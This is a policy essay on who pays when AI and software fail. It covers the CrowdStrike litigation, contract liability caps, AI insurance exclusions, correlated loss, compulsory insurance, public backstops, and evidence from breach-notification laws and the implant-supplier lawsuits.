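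There appears to have been no later ruling on Delta's claims. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike wrote that the two sides were still gathering evidence. It has also sued Delta, blaming the airline's negligence for the number of cancellations. On 20 May 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of passengers' proposed class action against CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike still incurred outage-related costs, after insurance, of $60 million in the year to January 2025 and $118 million in the following year, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies*. It has also offered settlements to some customers. It calls the amounts immaterial, and its insurers will cover all of them.

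Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer refuses to pay for the airline's losses from the CrowdStrike outage, arguing that third parties have already compensated United in full.

### Limit what contracts can do

American courts already refuse to enforce some liability caps. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose California law for their American customers, and California's highest court held in April 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury. But courts normally enforce caps between businesses on liability for ordinary carelessness, which is the more common problem.

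The Biden administration's 2023 strategy proposed stopping vendors with market power from "fully" disclaiming liability by contract. A vendor could still cap its liability at $120,000, even if the customer lost $2.0 million, because a cap is not a full disclaimer. The proposal might cover a leading model provider, but a small integrator without market power could keep its one-sided terms.

The AI LEAD Act, the Senate bill on product liability for AI, would go further. It would make any contract term between a developer and a deployer unenforceable if it waived rights, restricted where or how a claim could be brought, or unreasonably limited liability for harm. Courts would have to decide which limits are unreasonable. A cap of one year's fees might be reasonable for a transcription tool but not for a tool that schedules medicine. The bill may not cover the contract between the provider and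 the integrator, since the integrator would probably count as a developer too.

In the European Union, the Product Liability Directive's ban on excluding liability protects only the patients. It does not stop the provider from limiting what it owes the integrator, and whether such a limit is valid depends mainly on national law. The directive expressly covers only one such limit, a waiver of recourse against a micro or small software supplier. If the provider was a start-up with such a waiver, the integrator would recover nothing from it and bear $900,000.

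A large provider might ask for the same waiver. The integrator could object that the directive's special rule for small suppliers would be unnecessary if any supplier could get a waiver. The provider could reply that the directive leaves other recourse to national law, and no court has yet settled the point.

For injuries, the law should let a firm that has compensated a victim recover the other firms' full shares from them, regardless of their contracts. Otherwise a provider with strong bargaining power can sell a bad model and leave a weaker integrator to pay the compensation. An exception for small suppliers is sensible, because a start-up could not pay anyway. Liability caps are easier to defend for purely financial loss between businesses, if the customer could have negotiated a higher cap and the vendor was not grossly negligent.

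### Check what the insurance covers

American businesses usually buy a commercial general liability policy in case they injure people or damage property. Many insurers use standard wording from ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Until recently that wording did not mention AI. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are moving toward clauses that expressly cover AI or, more often, exclude it.

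In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest (CG 40 47) removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, according to Carrier Management (2026). By July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. The definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), so the medication assistant's schedules would almost certainly count.

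Jones Day (2026) points out that the ISO exclusion is optional and that an integrator's AI losses may fall under other policies, such as cyber insurance, directors' insurance, or technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a firm's products and services. Jones Day advises policyholders, so it has reason to read policies generously. These other policies tend to exclude bodily injury because insurers expect the general liability policy to cover it. An integrator with CG 40 47 in its general liability policy could therefore be insured if its software sends a wrong bill but uninsured if it leaves out a dose.

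Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In April 2025, the Canadian start-up Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims and losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Such a policy might pay if a model's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. It would help less if the model performed as expected and one of its ordinary errors hurt someone.

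An insurer that has paid its customer can often take over the customer's claim against whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. Insurers of nonprofit organisations have used it against Blackbaud, a software company that suffered a ransomware attack in 2020, and in 2026 Delaware's highest court let their case continue. One lawyer told Law360 that covering every customer's losses could become too expensive for companies that sell online software. But the courts have not yet decided how the liability caps in Blackbaud's contracts affect the claim. An insurer normally gets only the rights its customer had, so a valid cap would limit the insurer too.

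### When the integrator cannot pay

Patients most need the integrator to have insurance when it is insolvent, because a standard general liability policy still pays victims after the policyholder goes bankrupt. But if the policy contains the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer can refuse to pay.

The table shows how much of the $1.0 million in injuries each party bears, in thousands of dollars. The US rows assume a state that divides liability by fault. The integrator is uninsured in every row and pays nothing where it is insolvent.

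| Situation | Patients | Provider | Integrator | Home-care company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, model at fault, everyone can pay | 0 | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| US, model at fault, integrator must indemnify provider | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| US, model at fault, integrator insolvent | 200 | 700 | 0 | 100 |
| US, integration at fault, integrator insolvent | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| EU, model at fault, $120,000 cap on recourse | 0 | 120 | 780 | 100 |
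| EU, model at fault, integrator insolvent | 0 | 900 | 0 | 100 |

When the model is at fault, European patients can collect the full amount from the provider, regardless of the cap in the provider's contract with the integrator. The provider can recover $100,000 from the home-care company if national law allows, but it bears the integrator's share because the integrator has no money.

When the integration is at fault, the patients have no claim against the provider in either system, because its model was sound. In the American state they lose $900,000. In Europe they would have to sue the home-care company under national law. Germany generally makes wrongdoers jointly liable, so a company only 10 percent at fault could have to pay the full $1.0 million. If the company had done nothing wrong, the patients might recover nothing.

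The home-care company is also at high risk of having to bear its own losses. Even with a negligence statute and no cap, it can recover from an insolvent integrator only what the bankruptcy leaves for creditors.

### Require insurance

Many countries make drivers carry insurance because a careless driver may be unable to pay for the injuries they cause. Gabriel Weil has proposed a similar requirement for developers of AI systems with dangerous capabilities, with more cover for more dangerous systems. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the European Commission left it out of the AI Liability Directive, which has since been withdrawn.

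If the law had required the integrator to carry $1.0 million of injury cover, the patients would have lost nothing in any row of the table. The law would also have to ban exclusions such as CG 40 47 from the compulsory policy. Otherwise, the integrator could meet the requirement with a policy that did not cover its main risk.

If no insurer will cover a new kind of product, compulsory insurance effectively bans it, and private insurers decide who may enter the market. Large model providers could insure themselves, so the rule would burden small integrators most. Lawmakers should therefore limit the requirement to systems that can physically injure people, and let a firm meet it through a guarantee from its model provider or a shared fund.

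### When one model fails for thousands of customers

Insurers can usually predict their total losses because one customer's accident has little to do with another's. AI makes those losses harder to predict because thousands of products may depend on the same model and fail together, which insurers call correlated loss.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 integrators, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below one in 500, so the insurer is fairly safe with $20 million available.

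Now suppose that all 1,000 use one model, which has a 1 percent chance a year of failing for everybody. The expected cost is still $10 million, but in a year when the model fails, the insurer owes $1 billion. It must either hold far more money in reserve, which makes the policies much more expensive, or refuse to cover the risk. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake.

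Selling policies in many countries or industries does not spread an insurer's risk much if the customers all depend on the same few models. The CrowdStrike outage was a mild example. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that it cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of this.

Correlated loss is also the best argument for letting providers cap their liability for financial harm. If a provider owes each customer at most a year's fees, its total liability to customers cannot exceed a year's revenue from them, even if its model fails them all at once. But any loss above the cap stays with the customers, many of whom have just learned that their own insurance policies exclude AI.

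### Decide whether the public should pay for the worst losses

A public backstop is a government promise to pay part of the losses that private insurers cannot bear. The United States has had one for terrorism since 2002. After a large attack, the government pays 80 percent of an insurer's covered losses above a deductible. The program covers only events that the Treasury certifies as acts of terrorism, so damage caused by an AI model's own error would not qualify, however large.

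The Biden administration promised in its 2023 strategy to explore a federal backstop for catastrophic cyber incidents, but Congress has not created one. The main objection is that taxpayers would pay for the mistakes of some of the world's richest companies. A backstop could also make those companies less careful, since they would keep the profits from a risky release but bear only part of the losses.

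American nuclear law offers a way around this. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator of a large reactor buys as much private insurance as it reasonably can. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators must contribute to a common fund. A similar law for AI could make insurers pay the first $100 million of the $1 billion loss and charge the other $900 million to the large model providers over several years. The government would lend the money so that victims did not have to wait. Each provider would have a reason to worry about its rivals' testing as well as its own, although a careful provider could fairly complain about paying for a careless one. Lawmakers could partly address this by making the provider that caused the loss pay first, up to an amount it could survive.

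## Test whether liability improves security

Much of the case for liability reform depends on the claim that vendors who have to pay for harm will write safer software. No study appears to have tested this directly. American vendors have never been broadly liable for financial loss, and the European Union's new rules have yet to take effect. The nearest evidence comes from laws that make companies disclose data breaches and from lawsuits over medical devices. Economists have also modeled liability along the AI supply chain, but their results show only what follows from the models' assumptions.

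A lawmaker should therefore treat reform partly as an experiment and start collecting figures before the law takes effect.

### Choose the measures early

The number of vulnerabilities reported each year is a misleading measure of security when AI makes flaws much easier to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that a payroll program contains 300 vulnerabilities. In the first year researchers find 15 and the vendor fixes them all, leaving 285. In the second year an AI tool finds 150 and the vendor again fixes them all, leaving 135. Reports have risen tenfold, yet the program is much safer. The count can also fall when security hasn't improved, for example because the vendor has stopped looking for flaws.

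For a fairer test, a regulator could keep copies of programs released before the law, then run the same AI tool for the same number of hours on those copies and on later releases. If the tool finds path traversal in 12 percent of the old releases and 5 percent of the new ones, vendors have become better at avoiding that flaw.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to repair | Days from a report to a working fix | Vendors may rush out bad patches |
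| Recurrence | Share of releases with a well-known flaw, using the same search | A better tool finds more flaws in the same code |
| Victims' losses | Losses from attacks and crashes, minus compensation | Victims report more once they can sue |
| Prices | Price of the same product on the same contract terms | A higher price may include better protection |
| Market exit | Products withdrawn, and what customers use instead | Losing a dangerous product may be a benefit |
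| Litigation cost | Both sides' spending, and the share of payments that reaches victims | Many settlements are confidential |

A fix protects nobody until customers install it, so the regulator should measure separately how long installation takes. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) tracked server software at more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations from 2000 to 2018 and found that 57 percent used software with severe vulnerabilities even when secure versions were available. Making vendors liable may do little to shorten that delay unless they also make updates easier to install.

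For AI, the record should also show which firm did what. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) offers a usable scheme and applies it to 1,901 AI incidents. For each one, it identifies who used the system, who put it on the market, and who supplied the part that failed. It takes this information from articles about the incident, because the incident databases define these roles differently.

Jury verdicts are a less reliable record of fault. Some states deny compensation to a victim who was mostly to blame, while others only reduce the award. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries in the first group were less likely to put the victim's share of fault above 50 percent. Changing the rule can therefore change the percentages juries assign, even when the parties behave the same way.

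The regulator also needs a comparison group, because AI is changing how vendors write and test code regardless of the law. Congress could apply the law to some kinds of software a year or two before others. Europe will provide only a weak comparison, because vendors often sell the same program in countries that have implemented the Product Liability Directive and in countries that have not yet done so. The directive also does not cover businesses' financial losses, so its effects cannot show what would happen if vendors had to pay for them.

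### What breach-notification laws changed

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches, and every other state later followed. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) examines whether companies responded by taking more care. It compares the web server software of companies based in California with that of companies elsewhere, before and after the law, using data on 213,810 companies. Companies with older server software were more likely to suffer a breach, so the software's age is a reasonable, if partial, measure of security.

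The law made Californian companies' server software 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer than it would otherwise have been. One of these estimates comes to about ten days. Larger firms responded most. The improvement was small, though the comparison may understate it because companies in other states also had to comply if they did business in California.

Researchers disagree about whether laws that force companies to reveal breaches have reduced the number of breaches. Some comparisons of states found no decline, while others found a significant one. Breaches are hard to count before and after such a law because the law itself changes how many become known. Murciano-Goroff cites a study by Romanosky and colleagues that found identity theft fell by an average of 6.1 percent.

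These results are an imperfect guide to liability. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) explain in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* that lawmakers expected disclosure laws to work by making companies afraid of losing customers. A liable vendor would owe damages even if every customer stayed. Liability should therefore be a stronger incentive, but the vendor may respond by saving money for lawsuits instead of fixing its code. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* reports that American companies held more cash after states passed disclosure laws, and that companies reduced investment after a breach. A regulator should therefore record both what vendors spend on security and what they set aside for lawsuits.

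The closest evidence on safe harbors comes from hospitals. Some states' laws excuse a company from notifying customers if the lost data was encrypted. Miller and Tucker, whose work Murciano-Goroff summarizes, found more investment in encryption in states with that exemption. This suggests that firms will adopt a practice if the law specifically rewards it. It is weaker evidence about overall security, because encryption limits what thieves can read but does not keep them out. No study appears to have measured whether the safe harbors in Ohio, Connecticut or Utah reduced breaches.

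### When lawsuits reached the suppliers of implant materials

The best evidence on how liability affects a supply chain comes from medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Each one contained about five cents' worth of a DuPont polymer. Surgeons then found that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990.

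Patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont instead. The component-parts doctrine helped DuPont win every case that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40 million. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the material.

Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants, and makers of materials for other devices began to fear being sued too. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling to manufacturers of permanent implants. In one survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers. Many suppliers that kept selling demanded indemnities and proof of insurance.

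Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured what this did to new inventions. They divided 46,645 American medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995 into narrow technical categories, then compared implants with other devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients' fears and lawsuits against the device makers could explain a fall there. Had the earlier pattern continued, each implant category would have had 1.54 patents a year after 1990. The actual number was about 0.56 lower, a fall of 36 percent.

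Their model explains why a supplier might leave instead of raising its price. Suppose the keenest implant maker would pay $1 for a unit of material, and demand falls steadily as the price rises, so that at price *p* the supplier sells a fraction 1 − *p* of the possible units. If each unit also brings an expected legal cost *l*, and making it costs nothing, the supplier's profit is

(*p* − *l*) × (1 − *p*)

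which is highest when *p* = (1 + *l*)/2. With no legal cost, the supplier charges 50 cents and sells to half the market. With a legal cost of 60 cents, it charges 80 cents and sells to a fifth. Once the legal cost reaches $1, no price earns a profit. Leaving costs a large supplier little, because it has other customers. One estimate put the implant market for polymers at 0.005 percent of the suppliers' revenue from other industries.

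The other results fit this account. American implant makers' patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had easier access to suppliers outside the United States. Applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new implants also fell, by roughly half in the preferred estimate. Patenting of the polymers did not fall, even at DuPont.

But counts of patents and applications don't measure the value of new products to patients. Galasso and Luo estimate the lost value at $4.1 billion a year or more, but their estimate doesn't fully count the injuries that fewer or safer implants may have prevented. They also accept that the loss of suppliers may not be the only cause of the decline.

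Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It lets a supplier of raw materials or bulk components ask a court to dismiss it from a lawsuit early if the material was not defective and the supplier did not help design, test or produce the implant. Four or five years later, implant patenting had recovered. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive because implant makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers better indemnities.

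### Compare a model provider with DuPont

Like DuPont, a model provider sells one general-purpose input to many industries, often to small firms that could go bankrupt after a serious accident, and may know little about how each customer uses it. DuPont used to state that its materials were not made for medical use, much as OpenAI states in its terms that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same withdrawal could happen.

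AI providers differ from DuPont mainly in how much control they have over their product. DuPont could not alter a polymer inside a patient's jaw, but a provider that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it, monitor its use and block dangerous requests. The model may also produce the harmful output itself, whereas DuPont's polymer was sound and the harm came from how Vitek used it. A provider may earn enough from medicine or finance to make staying in those markets worthwhile. A developer that publishes a model's weights is closer to DuPont, because it gives up most of that control.

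A drafter who copies the 1998 act should define "supplier" carefully. Rogers, Fornadel and Crolley (2021), in *Connell v. Lima Corporate and the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, describe a federal appeals court ruling that protected the maker of a nearly complete part of a hip implant. A similar reading of an AI law could protect a provider that built most of a medical assistant and left the integrator to add only branding and a login page.

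The act's procedure is more useful than its broad scope. A provider could ask for early dismissal if its model was sound and it did not help design the product. It would remain liable for defects in the model and for dangerous errors it knew about and could have corrected.

### What the formal models predict

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares making an AI developer liable with making the user liable. In its model, an expert such as a doctor asks an AI system whether to choose a risky treatment. The doctor can pay to check the answer, but checking catches only some hallucinations (plausible but false outputs). The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but the doctor cannot see how much it spends.

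If the doctor is liable, she has the right incentive to check, but the developer spends nothing on extra reliability because it can't charge more for an improvement the doctor cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but the doctor may check too little because someone else will pay. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the user liable is better only when human checking is essential. As the technology improves, the case for making the developer liable gets stronger.

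Checking by doctors can also weaken the developer's incentive to improve reliability. Suppose the treatment would harm one patient in five, each injury costs $1 million, and an unreliable answer is no better than a coin toss. Raising the share of reliable answers from 90 to 91 percent prevents a wrong recommendation to treat in one case in 1,000 (0.01 × ½ × 0.2), which saves a liable developer $1,000 per patient. If doctors check every recommendation to treat and catch 60 percent of hallucinations, the same improvement saves the developer $400 per patient.

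The model has only two parties, so it does not show how to divide liability between a model provider and an integrator. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that serves several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and the provider benefits from a safer AI model only through the fees it negotiates. It may invest too little because it receives only part of the value of its improvements. Making the provider liable does not necessarily help, because in one version of Tsoy's model the provider passes the cost on through higher fees and invests no more than before. Tsoy's model covers minor errors, not catastrophes.

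Rules for one layer can also change behavior in another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak safety requirement for integrators alone can make the finished product less safe, because the provider does less safety work when it knows the integrator must make up the difference. Requirements for both firms can make the product safer and leave both better off. Tsoy, who assumes different costs and includes competition among integrators, does not find this effect. Both papers model minimum safety standards rather than damages after an accident.

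Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East that asking which single firm is best placed to prevent harm misses the point. That is a fair criticism of any rule that makes only the integrator liable and gives it no recourse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the economics of accidents, that when several parties can reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will tend to do too little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this to deployers, which check AI systems too little if they bear only part of the harm.

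Full liability may still be too much in some cases. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both use an AI tool to search the bank's software for flaws. Greater liability makes the bank repair more, but the attacker expects those repairs and hurries, and the extra spending on defense can exceed the harm it prevents. Full liability becomes the best rule if few flaws are open to attack at the start and the bank gets the tool long enough before the attacker does.

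### Weigh the objections

The implant study supports the objection that liability discourages innovation, but earlier studies suggest that liability can encourage it. According to Galasso and Luo, Viscusi and Moore found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent more on research, though this is only a correlation. Galasso and Luo's own 2017 study found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to want safer devices.

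Galasso and Luo's later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), examines lawsuits against the makers of finished devices. It follows 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was a defendant, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new product in the category under dispute. The decline did not spread to other categories, and it ended soon after the litigation. The firms' patenting did not slow, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer.

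Suing the firm that designed the product therefore seems to do less lasting damage than suing a distant supplier. This may not fully apply to software. The litigation lasted seven years on average, a long time to delay a software product. The lawsuits were also about injuries and involved large firms.

Liability threatens small firms more than large ones. Implant patenting fell for firms of every size, but less for the six largest patent holders, which could probably afford to indemnify suppliers or find materials abroad. California's breach law had the most effect on larger companies, so a new duty may improve big vendors' products while small vendors struggle to respond. Damages caps and shared testing would help small vendors. Lawmakers should also check which small vendors leave the market, because the law has worked if a vendor leaves because its product caused more harm than it was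 worth.

DuPont's legal costs are good evidence for the objection about wasteful litigation. In SC Media's *Software liability*, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, worries that people would exploit a new liability regime for money. He prefers a safe harbor and helped draft a failed New Jersey bill that would have let companies ask the state for a nonbinding opinion on whether they qualified for one.

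Requiring claimants to name the missing precaution and attach an expert's statement would address some of this concern without blocking good claims. Removing lawsuits altogether, however, could make products less safe. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval protects the most strictly reviewed devices from many state-law claims, litigation over those devices fell. But Galasso and Luo's results suggest that litigation also pushes firms toward safer designs.

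Vendors may also hide flaws to avoid being sued. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA kept some reports of device failures in an undisclosed database. Galasso and Luo compared these with public reports to show that public information makes lawsuits more likely, which gives firms a reason to keep problems quiet. Lawyers also advise defendants to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, because claimants may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. A software vendor might delay a patch for the same reason.

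A statute could prevent that by barring claimants from using a patch as proof of an earlier defect, while still letting them show what the vendor knew and when. It should also specify which records vendors must keep. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that the best liability rule for medical AI depends on what the records can prove, and that developers can design those records with future lawsuits in mind. If vendors decide what to log, some will keep logs that reveal little. A regulator could check for this by testing a random sample of products itself and comparing the flaws it finds with those the vendors disclosed.
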